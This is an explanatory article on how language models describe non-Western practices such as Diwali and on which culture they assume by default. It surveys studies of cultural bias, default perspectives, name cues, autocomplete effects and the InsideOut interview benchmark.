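# How Language Models Represent Non-Western Practices such as Festivals and Yoga

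## What it means for a model to represent a practice

A large language model is a computer program that produces text piece by piece, based on patterns in the text it learned from. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are assistants that run on such models. People ask them about festivals, rites, diets and exercises, as they once consulted encyclopedias. The reply is a representation of the practice, meaning a description that stands in for it, often for a reader who will never see the practice itself. Researchers are particularly interested in practices from outside Europe and North America because they suspect that models learned about these mostly from outsiders' accounts.

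### The making of an assistant

Developers build an assistant in stages, and the largest by far is pretraining. In this stage, the model repeatedly predicts the next token, which is a word or a fragment of one, across an enormous collection of web pages, books and other writing. When a prediction is wrong, the training procedure slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the right token more probable. The name Rama becomes likely after "Diwali marks the return of" because many writers have finished the sentence that way, not because anyone entered facts about Diwali by hand.

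A pretrained model will continue a question in any of the ways that text on the internet might, which makes it a poor assistant. To fix this, developers use instruction tuning, which trains the model further on a much smaller set of requests paired with good replies, until it answers when someone asks. They then train it on human preferences. People mark the better of two replies to the same request, and developers train a second model to predict those marks, then adjust the assistant towards replies that the second model scores highly. In some versions, a model compares the replies instead, guided by written principles. Many assistants also search the web before answering, so their replies can reflect the standpoint of the pages they find.

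Each stage of training affects how a model describes a festival. Pretraining determines which statements the model produces most readily. Instruction tuning teaches it to answer in a certain form, length and tone. Preference training favours the descriptions that raters liked, and a rater who has never taken part in the festival can judge whether a description is clear and pleasant far more easily than whether it is correct.

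### Why every answer selects

An assistant asked "What is Diwali?" can easily explain that the name comes from a Sanskrit compound meaning a row of lights, and that the festival usually runs for five days around a new moon in October or November. *A Glowing Recognition* (2025), a background note from the Indian government's Press Information Bureau, also lists nine legends that people attach to the festival, the rites of each day, and the potters, sweet-makers and jewellers who depend on the season's trade. A 150-word reply has room for only a small part of this, so even if every statement in it is true, it still reflects a choice about what to include.

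In *AI's Regimes of Representation*, Qadri, Shelby and colleagues (2023) draw on the cultural theorist Stuart Hall to argue that no representation is the "true" one, since every representation is a social construction with a history. A single claim about Diwali can still be false, even if no selection of claims about it is the uniquely correct one.

*Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (Dhingra, 2026) sorts a language model's tasks by whether variation in the output is desirable or a fault. When a question has one correct answer, the model should converge on it, and variation means error. When the aim is to represent people fairly, convergence is the fault, because the dominant group's version crowds out the rest. Answering "What is Diwali?" requires both consistency and variation. The model should always give the same date for the festival in a given year, but it should vary the story behind the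 festival, or at least show that there are several.

### Three faults in an answer

Flattening means presenting a practice that varies by region, sect, caste or class as if it had one form. When UNESCO, the United Nations' cultural agency, added Diwali to its heritage list in December 2025, the German broadcaster DW explained the festival in three sentences. DW called it one of Hinduism's most significant and widely observed festivals, celebrated over five days by millions of people, including Sikhs and Jains. It also said that Diwali falls on the new moon in late October or November and symbolises the triumph of good over evil.

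A fact-checker would probably pass all three sentences, but a reader will still come away believing that everyone who lights a lamp that week is celebrating the same thing for the same reason. Religion News Service's *More than 1 billion people celebrate on Diwali* (2019) warns against this belief. On the same day, Sikhs commemorate Guru Hargobind's release from prison and Jains the final liberation of their teacher Mahavira. Hindus tell different stories in the north and the south, and the historian Pillai writes in *The many beginnings of Diwali* (2019) that even for them the festival "can only be spoken of in the plural".

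It would be unfair to judge three sentences in a news item too harshly, and as far as anyone knows, people wrote them without a model's help. But their shortness is only a partial excuse, since "The stories differ by region, and Jains and Sikhs mark events of their own on the same day" takes just eighteen words. To avoid flattening a practice, an answer needs to indicate that other versions exist, but it need not list them all.

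Checking sentences one at a time will not detect this fault. Suppose that seven in ten written accounts of Diwali open with Rama's return from exile. A model that reproduced this mix would open with Rama in seven replies out of ten, while a model that always used the most likely opening would do so in every reply. The second model would leave out the other openings without stating anything false. Dhingra distinguishes variety across repeated answers from variety within one answer. For a festival, variety within one answer matters more to the person asking, who will usually see only one reply.

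Romanticising a practice means describing it as more ancient, spiritual, colourful or harmonious than those who live with it would. The Press Information Bureau's note on Diwali is a good example. It describes lamps with "a warm golden glow" and bustling markets, and states that nothing in the festival harms social cohesion. By contrast, *Delhi Records Most Polluted Diwali In Five Years, AQI At 371* (2026), a news agency report in Deccan Chronicle, gives the city's average air quality index on the day of the festival as 376, the worst Diwali figure since 2021. The next morning, 14 of 51 monitoring stations recorded "severe" air quality. Fireworks are one of several causes, and the government note does mention low-emission "green crackers", but only as a sign of progress.

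Here the romanticising comes from inside the country, from an office celebrating a heritage listing, which shows that insiders can do this as well as tourists. The phrase "those who live with it" therefore has to cover more than the festival's promoters, including people such as a Delhi resident with asthma who breathes the smoke from Diwali fireworks.

A misstatement is a claim about a practice that knowledgeable members of the community judge false. The simplest cases involve dates. A model that gave 8 November, the main day of Diwali in 2026, as the festival's fixed date would be wrong about each of the five previous years, which Deccan Chronicle lists. Other cases are harder for an outsider to spot. Unlike the DW summary, *What is Diwali?*, Newcombe's explainer for the Open University, sets out the northern, southern, Jain and Sikh accounts in a few lines. But it calls the sixth Sikh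 guru "Guru Hargobind Singh", where Sikhs say Guru Hargobind. An answer can therefore contain either flattening or a misstatement without the other.

The definition depends on the judgement of "knowledgeable members", who do not always agree. In American University's *What to Know About Diwali* (2024), the scholar Malini Ranganathan says that the "demons" of the Diwali stories are lower-caste and Adivasi (Indigenous) people, and that some communities hold counter-celebrations in their honour. Kalyani, a doctoral student writing in the Indian outlet ThePrint, traces a Dalit-Bahujan festival of lamps to the Buddhist tradition of the emperor Ashoka, and complains that mainstream history has shunned this account. (Dalits are the castes that others once treated as untouchable; Bahujan, "the many", is a wider term for oppressed castes.)

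Many Hindus would reject both claims and would call it a misstatement if a model repeated Ranganathan's reading as settled fact. But if the model left the reading out, the people who hold the counter-celebrations could fairly say that it had reduced the festival to an upper-caste story. The reply can address both objections by reporting who holds the view and who disputes it. This makes the reply longer, so the model still has to select what to include.

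### Ideas from older media

Researchers on AI borrow heavily from earlier studies of how books, newspapers and films portray other people's cultures. The most famous idea they borrow is Orientalism, from the literary scholar Edward Said's 1978 book of that name. Said argued that Western writers and academics had turned the many societies of Asia and the Middle East into one "Orient", strange and backward, against which Europe could define itself. He thought such writing also served colonial rule, since it made it seem natural for outsiders to run those societies.

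The term "tourist gaze" comes from the sociologist John Urry, who used it as a book title in 1990. Visitors arrive with expectations from brochures, photographs and films, and they look for the sights that confirm them. Hosts learn what visitors want and arrange it for them, which makes the expectations partly true.

In 1978 the sociologist Gaye Tuchman applied the phrase "symbolic annihilation" to the American mass media's treatment of women, who were either missing or shown only in trivial or demeaning roles. *Risks of Cultural Erasure in Large Language Models* (Qadri, Davani and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea to text from models and distinguishes omission, which leaves a culture out, from simplification, which presents only one dimension of it. For simplification, the paper also cites the novelist Chimamanda Ngozi Adichie's "single story", the one narrative that outsiders keep telling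 about a place until they can imagine no other.

Simplification is close to what flattening means here, and the tourist gaze helps to explain romanticising. None of the three ideas helps much with misstatements, which require knowledge of the facts. They also fit the Indian examples imperfectly, because all three were designed to expose one group's power over another, which in Orientalism is the West's power over the East. The mythologist Pattanaik (2025) objects to attempts within India to institutionalise Hinduism by making it uniform, and proposes Diwali's regional diversity as the antidote. A model could learn a flattened version of Diwali from Indian sources that promote this uniformity, even if its training text included no Western authors.

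### What "non-Western" leaves out

The label "non-Western" covers most of humanity and defines its members only by what they are not. Obon in Japan, Diwali in Gujarat and a naming ceremony in Lagos have no more in common with one another than any of them has with Christmas. The label also hides differences in status within a region. When Qadri, Shelby and colleagues consulted South Asians about AI-made pictures, participants objected to Western views of their countries, but Pakistanis and Bangladeshis also objected to India standing in for all of South Asia, and some Indians objected to upper-caste northern customs standing in for India. Practices labelled non-Western also take place in the West. Newcombe points to large Diwali celebrations in Leicester, Wolverhampton and Belfast. The term remains in use because so much of the research is organised around it, and it is tolerable as long as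 nobody takes it to name a culture.

Culture is hard to count, so researchers need something else they can count. According to Dhingra, research on language technology rarely defines culture explicitly and instead uses stand-ins such as a region, a language, or a topic like food or etiquette. Qadri, Davani and colleagues chose cities, partly because governments record ethnicity in different ways or not at all. Such stand-ins are understandable because lists of countries, languages and cities exist, as do people who can speak for them.

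Using a country or language as a stand-in for a culture hides the same differences that flattening erases. If the unit is "India", a Tamil Brahmin, a Punjabi Sikh and a Dalit Buddhist all count as members of the same culture, and a model that described only one of their festivals could still look well informed about India. Language is no better as a unit, since Hindi speakers differ by caste and religion, and many Sikhs in Birmingham ask their questions in English. How far this undermines country-level scores depends on the test.

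### Why a poor description may do harm

A flat paragraph about Diwali is a minor flaw, and the case for treating it as a possible harm rests mainly on how widely the models are used. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* put the assistant's weekly users at 700 million in 2025, with information-seeking among their everyday uses. Evangelicals Now's *70 million religious questions put to ChatGPT each week* (2026) reports a later OpenAI estimate, for the year to September 2026, that 45 per cent of these questions concerned Islam and 34 per cent Christianity. If no question was counted under more than one religion, about 15 million a week concerned all other traditions combined.

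That remainder is hard to interpret. In *OpenAI's Religion Report But No Breakdown for Pagan Requests*, Tejeda y Moreno (2026) asks how OpenAI recognises and counts questions about minority faiths. Christian Today's *Half of Christian questions on ChatGPT are attempts to understand the Bible* also notes that some people who ask about a religion may be trying to learn about a faith other than their own.

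Language models also explain traditions to people who already belong to them. *Need spiritual guidance?* (Bharath, 2026), an Associated Press report from Chennai, describes a Hindu family that turned to chatbots after a well-known guru told a grieving mother that her daughter's death was due to karma. The yoga instructor who told the reporter this story found ChatGPT easier to approach because it was not judgmental. Some gurus now offer chatbots based on their own teachings, and a service called GitaGPT draws its answers from the Bhagavad Gita, a Hindu scripture.

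Researchers call it representational harm when a group disappears from view or appears only as a stereotype. Dhingra adds that such distortions can pass into systems that make decisions about people and cause material harm there. Qadri, Shelby and colleagues also worry about identity, and quote a Pakistani participant's fear that without better portrayals "we stop imagining ourselves to be what we are". These researchers infer the risks from what newspapers, film and television did in the past. They have not measured whether talking to a chatbot changes anyone's understanding of a festival.

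When a model's first answer describes only one version of Diwali, a newcomer has no reason to suppose there are others. Encyclopedias and newspapers presented a single version long before models did. Unlike them, an assistant can answer follow-up questions, and it will describe Kali worship in Bengal or the Sikh commemoration if the user knows enough to ask.

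## The culture a model assumes when the question names none

People rarely say which country they are in when they ask about something ordinary. "When do the school holidays start?" is an underspecified question, because the right answer depends on a place or community that the wording leaves out. An assistant could ask which place the person means or give answers for several, but it often just picks one. Its default perspective is the culture, standpoint or framework it adopts when the question does not ask for one.

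When a question names no culture, the model usually still has a few clues to the user's. The language of the question narrows the possibilities, though a question in Spanish could come from any of about twenty countries. A name may hint at a family's background. Many assistants also store facts about their users between conversations, and an earlier message may have mentioned a shop or a city. Researchers who study which culture a model assumes by default supply one of these clues, or none, and record which country appears in the answer.

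### Ten public holidays

Wang, Jiao and colleagues (2024) ran an early test of this kind in *Not All Countries Celebrate Thanksgiving*. They asked ChatGPT to list ten public holidays, first in English and then in ten other languages. They did the same for songs, books, films, celebrities, heroes, history and mountains. Each list earned one point for every item that, according to Wikipedia, belonged to the culture of the question's language. Thanksgiving therefore scored in English but not in Chinese, while New Year's Day scored in every language.

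Across the eight topics, ChatGPT averaged 7.3 points out of ten in English and 1.4 in the other languages. Its Chinese list of holidays included Thanksgiving, Halloween, St Patrick's Day and an Independence Day on 4 July. It also included Lunar New Year, but not the Mid-Autumn or Dragon Boat festivals. The Arabic list had the two Eids alongside Easter, Valentine's Day and Thanksgiving. The English list was the most international of the three, with Diwali, Lunar New Year and Bastille Day. ChatGPT did worse on songs than on holidays, scoring zero in every non-English language for which the paper gives a breakdown.

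ChatGPT had the information. When Wang and colleagues began the question with "In the culture of" and the name of the language, the average score for languages other than English rose from 1.4 to 9.9. Asking it more vaguely to consider the culture that goes with the language of the question did not help, and ChatGPT replied that it had no specific culture. The low scores therefore mostly measured a default, which users could override by adding one phrase.

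This scoring treats a language as a culture, a simplification the paper acknowledges. An Arabic speaker in Lebanon, where Christmas is a public holiday, would not find it out of place on the list. The models are also old, so the score of 1.4 may not describe current assistants.

### Emergency numbers and drinking ages

In *Location Not Found*, Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues (2026) tested 32 newer models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Their benchmark, LocQA, has 44 questions, such as "What is the national emergency phone number?", "What is the legal drinking age?" and "How many public holidays are there?" Each question has a definite answer that can differ between countries.

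Sixteen bilingual annotators translated the questions into 12 languages and looked up the answers for countries where at least a million people speak one of those languages natively. This produced 2,156 answers across 49 language-country pairs. The translations could not hint at a country. In Hebrew, for example, the annotators used the general word for a parliament, because "Knesset" would have revealed that the question was about Israel. The language was therefore the models' only clue to which country was meant.

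Mor-Lan and colleagues measured two kinds of bias. One, global bias, is the extent to which US norms appear in replies to questions in languages other than English. Counting every US answer would overstate this bias, because other countries sometimes share the same answer, as with the drinking age, which LocQA's data lists as 21 in both Indonesia and the United States. The researchers therefore took the share of replies that contained the US answer and subtracted the share they would expect from such coincidences. On average, 50 per cent of replies contained the US answer and 26 per cent were expected to, a bias of 24 percentage points. Individual models ranged from about zero for Falcon 3 to 42 points for Grok 4.

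A model judge, meaning a language model that grades the output of others, read the replies. People who checked 80 of its verdicts agreed with 92 per cent of them. It also sorted the American answers by what the reply had done with them:

| What the reply did | Average share of replies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Added the US answer to a correct local one (intrusion) | 17.5% | A Korean question about "my" phone code gets the codes for Korea, the US and Canada, and Japan |
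| Picked the local answer that matches the US one (selection) | 8.7% | A Spanish question about the emergency number gets 911, which is right for Mexico and wrong for Spain |
| Replaced the local answer with the US one (erasure) | 6.5% | A French question about when "the constitution" was signed gets the US Constitution of 1787 |
| Explained the local answer by comparing it with the US (framing) | 1.4% | A Spanish question about verb forms gets a comparison with English |

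About half of this is fairly mild. The Korean reply began by saying that the code depends on location, and its list could be useful to someone who might be anywhere. Erasure is more serious, and it affected roughly one reply in fifteen. The milder fault seems to come from training models to be helpful. Models gave more answers per question after instruction tuning than before it, and those that listed more answers had higher global bias because the additional answers so often included the US.

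The judge found no answer it could match in 18 per cent of replies, and in 51 per cent of one model's replies. Declining to guess can be sensible when the question is ambiguous, but it lowers the bias score, so a low score does not always mean a model is good at finding the right country. The ranking of models stayed much the same when the researchers left these replies out.

Mor-Lan and colleagues measured regional bias among countries that share a language by dividing each country's share of the answers in the models' replies by its share in the data. A score of 1 means fair representation. In Spanish, the United States, Spain, Mexico and Argentina scored above 1, while Honduras, Bolivia, Nicaragua and El Salvador scored below it. In French, the replies favored France over Haiti, Mali and the Democratic Republic of Congo. In English, they favored the United States over South Africa, New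 Zealand and Australia.

Countries with larger populations tended to score higher, but with diminishing returns. Each tenfold increase in speakers went with a score about 0.19 higher. Population accounted for about 41 per cent of the variation between countries.

A model may have good reason to take population into account. If it has to give one answer to a question in Spanish, Mexico's will be right for far more people than Honduras's. But if it always chooses Mexico's, Hondurans will always get the wrong answer. The score weights small and large countries almost equally, so it counts a reasonable choice as bias. The choice is harder to defend for a festival, because a reply can mention several versions.

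LocQA provides little direct evidence about festivals. The questions in its holiday and calendar category cover topics like weekends, the school year and the number of public holidays, and the US bias there was 19.5 points. The "leisure and culture" category has only three questions, on football World Cup wins, family size and the retirement age, none of which concerns anything a community celebrates. That category had a low US bias of 7 points and the strongest regional bias of any category.

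### Why Japan turns up so often

*Why are all LLMs Obsessed with Japanese Culture?* (Fernandez de Landa, Perez-Almendros and Camacho-Collados, 2026) tested which countries models choose when asked about culture in general. Its dataset, CROQ, has 1,320 questions such as "What traditional dances exist?" and "What legends explain the land?", in 24 languages including English, Chinese, Hausa, Assamese and Basque. Each question leaves the place unspecified and comes with the instruction "Be brief. Choose yourself the place." The researchers put the questions to eight models, including GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek V3.2. A language model then labeled each reply with the countries it was about.

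The language of the question had the strongest influence. Depending on the model, between 43 per cent (Command-R) and 78 per cent (GPT-4o-mini) of references were to countries where that language is official. This contrasts with the Chinese list that included Thanksgiving, though the tests are too different for a strict comparison. The share also varied by language, from 83 per cent in Assamese to 31 per cent in English. Questions in languages with less text on the web produced narrower answers, mostly about the countries where those languages are official.

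Japan was the outside country that five of the eight models mentioned most often. It tied for first with the United States for Gemini, while GPT-4o-mini and Command-R mentioned the US more often. In total, the eight models referred to Japan about 13,300 times, the US 9,500 times and India 3,900 times. The US ranked above Japan on geography and the economy, and Japan ranked third or fourth on politics and history. The researchers traced the concentration on a few countries mainly to training after pretraining.

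Japan's lead over the US is smaller than these totals suggest. The totals exclude references to a language's home countries, so they leave out the US when the question is in English and Japan when it is in Japanese. The English exclusion matters more, because English questions alone produced 2,893 of the references to Japan. Without these two languages, the totals are about 10,400 for Japan and 8,800 for the US, and each country leads in 11 of the other 22 languages. It is still surprising that models answering in Russian name Japan more than twice as often as the US.

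The instruction to choose a place also matters, because a person told to pick somewhere and describe its traditional dances might choose a famous example far from home too. Few users ask questions this way, so CROQ shows which countries models name when they have to pick one, but it is weaker evidence of how they would answer an ordinary question.

Even so, the result doesn't fit the claim that defaults are simply Western, and neither does a finding in *Presumed Cultural Identity* (Pawar, Arora and colleagues, 2025). The paper asked models for suggestions about food, clothing, traditions and rituals without describing the user. The models referred to Japan and India most often.

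Models do show an American default on other kinds of question. *The American Ghost in the Machine* (2025) compared models' answers to survey questions with those of people in six countries. When no culture was named, GPT-5 and DeepSeek V3.1 gave answers closest to the American ones, and the next nearest country's answers were more than twice as far away. *The Culture Within* (2026) compared models' replies with documented behaviour in different countries. Naming the country improved the match far more for places outside the English-speaking world, because the replies already suited English-speaking countries without it.

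A single model can have several defaults. Miao, Zhu and Shwartz (2026), in *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding*, asked models to guess a user's country with no evidence. Most replies gave no guess, and the most common guess among the rest was the United States. Yet the same models gave prices in dollars and measurements in metric units, which Americans mostly don't use.

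The default therefore depends on what the question is about. On values and everyday conduct it is close to American, while a request for an example of a tradition is quite likely to produce a Japanese one. Models may have learned this pattern from English-language writing, which tends to treat American life as ordinary and to use the word "culture" for places that seem distinctive from outside. If so, the frequent references to Japan would themselves reflect a Western point of view. None of these studies tests that explanation, and mentioning Japan often doesn't mean that the models describe it well.

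### Guessing from a name

A user's name can hint at their culture, and assistants often have it. Pawar and colleagues cite an OpenAI finding that the most common item in ChatGPT's stored memories is the user's name. To test how names affect suggestions, they took 30 popular first names from each of 30 countries. They opened each conversation with the standing instruction "My name is [name]" and then asked for suggestions as before. A model judged whether each reply leaned towards a particular country. To isolate the name's effect, the researchers took how often replies leaned towards that country with the name and subtracted how often they did without it.

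Korean and Russian names had a large effect. With the model Llama, they raised the share of replies that leaned towards the matching country by 40 to 50 percentage points. Indian names also had a strong effect across models. Irish, Brazilian and Filipino names did not, and for some models they made the suggestions more mixed than they were without a name. The word "tradition" in a question rarely led to a national slant without a name, but with one it produced more slanted replies than any other word the researchers examined.

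Many names are common in several countries, but models favour some of those countries over others. For the name Maria, suggestions came from Mexico in 11.5 per cent of cases and from Portugal in 0.8 per cent. For Ali, they came from Turkey more often than from Iran, Morocco or Egypt. For James, they were mostly American and hardly ever Canadian.

Suppose that a woman with a Korean name asks what to cook for a family celebration, and the assistant suggests Korean dishes. This is helpful if she lives in Seoul, but not if she grew up in Leeds and wanted ideas for a Christmas lunch. The assistant has guessed her culture from her name alone, and nothing in the reply reveals this. The more closely a model fits its answer to what is typical of a group, the worse it serves members who are not typical. Pawar and colleagues want models to state such assumptions so that users can correct them.

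It is uncertain how far the figures for names apply to real use. In *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*, Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues (2026) gave seven models the same information about a user in six ways, including names, direct statements and past conversations. Direct statements generally had stronger effects than subtler cues, and the differences between groups of users changed with the cue. The groups were based on gender, race and age rather than nationality, but the warning against relying on a single cue also applies to the names study, in which every user introduced themselves at the start.

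### What a stored profile does

An assistant that keeps a profile of its user has less need to guess the user's culture. In *Alignment by Stereotyping*, Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) examined whether such profiles help. They gave seven models short profiles of 1,000 real respondents to the World Values Survey, an international study of people's beliefs. Each profile included details such as age, education, occupation and continent. The models then had to answer 55 of the survey's questions in a way that would suit that person.

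For five of the seven models, the profile brought the answers closer to what the person had said. It also moved them towards the group's typical answers. Zhong and colleagues counted how often a model's answers were closer to those typical answers than the person's own were. Among real people, comparing one member of a group with another gives a rate of about 50 per cent. GPT-5.1 reached 81 per cent, and Qwen2.5-72B, the model with the best average fit, reached 83 per cent. The models improved their average fit partly by treating people as more typical than they were. One smaller model also treated people as more typical, but its fit got worse.

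When the researchers replaced the profile with a conversation about careers that contained similar details, GPT-5.1's rate fell from 81 to 32 per cent, though its fit also declined. The survey measures values, but the same thing might happen with festivals. A profile that contains the words "Indian, Hindu" might lead a model to give the standard account of Diwali, even if the user's family worships Kali that night.

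Models can also ignore clues to a user's country that they can identify. In the study by Miao and colleagues, the best models could name the user's country about 80 per cent of the time from one hint, such as a mention of the Indian shopping site Flipkart, and almost always from two. They still often answered in units that people in that country do not use, unless the researchers told them to work out the user's background first.

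### When the default enters people's own writing

In the studies so far, people asked a model questions. Many people also use models as autocomplete in email programs and word processors, where there is often nowhere to say which country they are in. *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2024) tested this use with 60 Indians and 58 Americans who had lived in their own country all their lives. Each participant wrote four short texts in English: one each about a favourite food, a public figure, and a festival or holiday, and an email asking their boss for two weeks' leave. As they typed, about half saw suggestions of up to ten words from GPT-4o, which they could accept with the tab key.

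The researchers did not tell GPT-4o where the writer was. In a trial before the experiment, it gave Western suggestions by default, with or without the added instruction "Give American suggestions". It switched to Indian ones once the writer had typed something Indian. In the experiment, the first food it suggested was always pizza or sushi, and the first festival was always Christmas.

The suggestions supplied 53 per cent of the Indian writers' text and 42 per cent of the Americans'. The Indian writers also had to alter suggestions in slightly more of the tasks. Suggestions saved both groups time, but each accepted suggestion saved the Indian writers less.

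Agarwal and colleagues compared the essays by turning each one into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and calculating how similar the lists were, with 1 meaning identical. The average similarity between Indian and American essays rose from 0.48 without suggestions to 0.54 with them. Essays within each group also became more alike, so part of the effect is a general loss of variety. But suggestions moved Indian essays towards unaided American ones more than they moved American essays towards unaided Indian ones, although both shifts were small.

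A simple classifier trained to identify a writer's country was right about 91 per cent of the time when people wrote without suggestions and 84 per cent when they wrote with them. For the leave email, its accuracy fell from 83 to 60 per cent. That email mentions no dish or festival, so the change must lie in how people wrote. Corrected grammar does not explain the drop, because the suggestions did not reduce errors more for Indians than for Americans.

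The writers' choice of subject changed much less. Three of the 24 Indians who wrote without suggestions chose Christmas, as did five of the 36 who had them, nearly the same proportion. Sushi appeared in three essays by Indians who had suggestions and in none by those who did not. These numbers are too small to show a change in preferences, and most people clearly ignored the first suggestion and typed the festival they had in mind.

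The model's default culture had more influence on how Indian participants described their festivals and food. One participant, writing unaided, described worshipping the goddess Lakshmi with family at Diwali, and worshipping cows. Another, using the model's suggestions, called the festival "a time filled with happiness and warmth". An unaided writer described Malabar biryani, made with nutmeg and served with pickle and chutney, while a writer with suggestions praised the dish's "rich flavors and spices". Agarwal and colleagues argue that Indians who used the suggestions were describing their own culture from a Western perspective.

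The researchers picked these pairs as illustrations, and different people wrote the two halves of each, so the pairs can't show what any one writer would have written in the other condition. The paper also overstates the contrast. It states that details such as firecrackers were absent from the Diwali essays written with suggestions, but the example it prints mentions fireworks, oil lamps and cleaning the house, though it does leave out the worship.

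## Writing as an insider or as an outsider

A model also writes from a standpoint, either as an insider who shares a culture's assumptions or as an outsider who needs them explained. "We light the lamps after the puja" is written for a reader who knows what a puja is and probably has lamps at home. "Hindus perform a ritual of worship called a puja and then light small clay lamps" gives much the same information to someone who has never seen it done. Both sentences are accurate. Assistants seldom write "we" about a festival, so their stance usually shows in smaller things, such as which words they explain and what their questions are about.

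In *InsideOut*, Wan, Chen and Chang (2025) had models write interviews, because an interviewer's questions reveal what the interviewer already knows. The first version of the paper, *Which Cultural Lens Do Models Adopt?*, quotes two interviews with entrepreneurs. In one, the reporter asks an American what inspired their current venture and what challenges small businesses face. In the other, the reporter asks, "How do you think Chinese culture influences your approach to innovation and entrepreneurship?" and then asks how the company has integrated traditional Chinese values into its operations.

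The American gets to talk about a business, while the Chinese entrepreneur has to explain a culture. The questions put to the Chinese entrepreneur are neither false nor rude. Both prompts asked for an interview about the country's culture, and only the American script strayed from that.

### Four thousand interviews

The InsideOut benchmark has 400 prompts for each of ten countries: the United States, China, Russia, Zambia, Papua New Guinea, Mexico, India, the United Arab Emirates, Pakistan and Cuba. Each prompt asks for a full interview script, with questions and answers, as part of a report on the country's culture. The prompts cover every combination of four wordings, five ages, four first names (Raj, Amir, Priya and Isha for India) and five occupations (student, entrepreneur, artist, dancer and writer). The wordings do not specify where the reporter comes from or who will read the interview.

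Wan and colleagues gave the prompts to GPT-4o and to four smaller models from Meta, Mistral, Qwen and DeepSeek. OpenAI's o4-mini then judged, yes or no, whether the interviewer in each script used "language that suggests they are not part of the interviewee's culture". A yes counted as an outsider stance.

To check the judge, two college students labelled 100 of GPT-4o's scripts. Their agreement was 0.60 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 means the agreement expected by chance and 1 means perfect agreement. If each student had called half the scripts outsider, a kappa of 0.60 would mean that they agreed on 80 of the 100. Agreement among the students and the judge was 0.53 on a similar scale for three or more raters. The six other models tried as judges scored lower, from 0.38 down to −0.16.

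### How wide the gap is

The study has three measures:

- **Cultural Externality Percentage** is the share of a country's scripts that the judge labelled outsider.
- **Cultural Alignment Gap** is the difference between the US share and the average share for the other nine countries.
- **Cultural Perspective Deviation** is the standard deviation of the ten shares, which shows how widely they spread around their average.

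For GPT-4o, the outsider share was 6.50 per cent for the United States and averaged 58.22 per cent for the other nine countries, a gap of 51.72 percentage points. The share was 42.22 per cent for China, 46.94 for Pakistan, 50.91 for India, 57.31 for Mexico, 59.84 for Zambia, 61.54 for Russia, 62.47 for the Emirates, 70.22 for Cuba and 72.53 for Papua New Guinea.

The paper reports a standard deviation of 18.93, which comes from dividing by nine. Its printed formula divides by ten, the number of countries, and would give 17.96. The United States alone accounts for about two-thirds of the variation.

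| Model | United States | India | Papua New Guinea | Average of the nine | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 6.5% | 50.9% | 72.5% | 58.2% | 51.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.7% | 39.5% | 94.0% | 54.7% | 38.9 |
| Mistral 7B | 4.7% | 20.6% | 85.0% | 57.1% | 52.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 9.2% | 18.9% | 86.6% | 53.3% | 44.0 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 21.0% | 47.7% | 79.2% | 60.2% | 39.2 |

India's share ranges from about 19 per cent for Qwen to 51 per cent for GPT-4o, and is the lowest of the nine for every model except GPT-4o. One possible reason is that Indians write a lot of English online, though the study does not test this.

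The Indian figures are also the least reliable. Wan and colleagues later drew 50 prompts per country at random to test ways of correcting the bias. In that smaller set, before any correction, India's outsider share was 41 per cent for Mistral, 47 per cent for Qwen and 62 per cent for Llama. All three are more than 20 points above the figures in the table, a larger gap than random sampling would normally produce. The full set is larger and therefore more reliable, but it would be unwise to conclude that Qwen writes about India almost as an insider. The US figures were much more consistent, remaining low in the smaller set at 0 to 30 per cent.

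The choice of countries limits what readers can conclude from the gap. The paper describes a random draw of two countries from each of five continents, but its list has one African country and none from Western Europe. The comparison group for the United States therefore includes no other rich Western country. Interviews set in France or Australia might resemble the American ones or the Mexican ones, but the study didn't test this. It shows that models treat the United States differently from nine other places, which is a narrower finding than a divide between the West and everyone else.

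### Finding the words that stand out

Wan and colleagues also looked for words that were unusually common in one country's scripts. Simple counts don't identify these words, because words like "the" and "culture" are common in every country's scripts. Ratios exaggerate the importance of rare words. A word that appears twice in the Chinese scripts and never in the others has an infinite ratio, although two uses could easily be an accident.

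The log-odds method with a Dirichlet prior, which Monroe, Colaresi and Quinn proposed for political texts, deals with both problems. It gives every word some imaginary uses in both collections before comparing them, in proportion to how common the word is overall. *How Deep Is Representational Bias in LLMs?* (2025), which applied the method to stories involving caste and religion, takes the imaginary uses from a background collection. Let *y* be the word's count in one of the two collections plus its count in the background, and let *N* be the number of words in that collection plus the number in the background. The difference between collections 1 and 2 is then

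$$\delta = \log \frac{y_1}{N_1 - y_1} - \log \frac{y_2}{N_2 - y_2}$$

Dividing this difference by an estimate of its uncertainty gives the score that ranks the words:

$$z = \frac{\delta}{\sqrt{\dfrac{1}{y_1} + \dfrac{1}{y_2}}}$$

Suppose the background consists of two collections of 100,000 words each, one about China and one about Cuba. "Lantern" appears 60 times in the China collection and 5 times in the Cuba collection, while "zither" appears twice in the China collection and never in the Cuba collection. The difference δ is slightly larger for "zither" (0.69) than for "lantern" (0.58). But two uses are weak evidence, so "zither" has a *z* of only 0.8, while "lantern" has a *z* of 3.9 and ranks far higher.

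The appendix to *InsideOut* gives a simpler version, which adds the same constant to every count and ignores the sizes of the collections. A word then scores above zero only if it appears more times in one country's scripts than in all the other countries' scripts combined. This favours names and local objects.

For China, the top words included "confucianism", "filial", "piety", "lunar", "dragon", "dynasty" and "lantern". For Pakistan, they included "prophet", "devotion", "sacrifice", "punjab" and "kebabs". For Papua New Guinea, they included "tribes", "feathers", "headdresses", "shells", "mud" and "ceremonial". The American list also had local references, such as "jazz" and "california", but it included "inclusion", "individualism", "immigrants" and "systemic" as well.

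Wan and colleagues go a little too far in reading the non-American lists as stereotypes. Any fair set of interviews about China would mention the lunar calendar more often than interviews about Cuba would. The method finds words that appear more often in one country's scripts than in other countries' scripts, but it doesn't measure how often people in China would bring up dragons themselves. "Hassan" is on Pakistan's list because the researchers put that name in the prompts.

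The American list is better evidence of a difference in stance, because it includes "inclusion" and "systemic", words that Americans use when they argue about their own society. People in Pakistan and Papua New Guinea argue about their societies too, but the lists for those countries contain hardly any such words.

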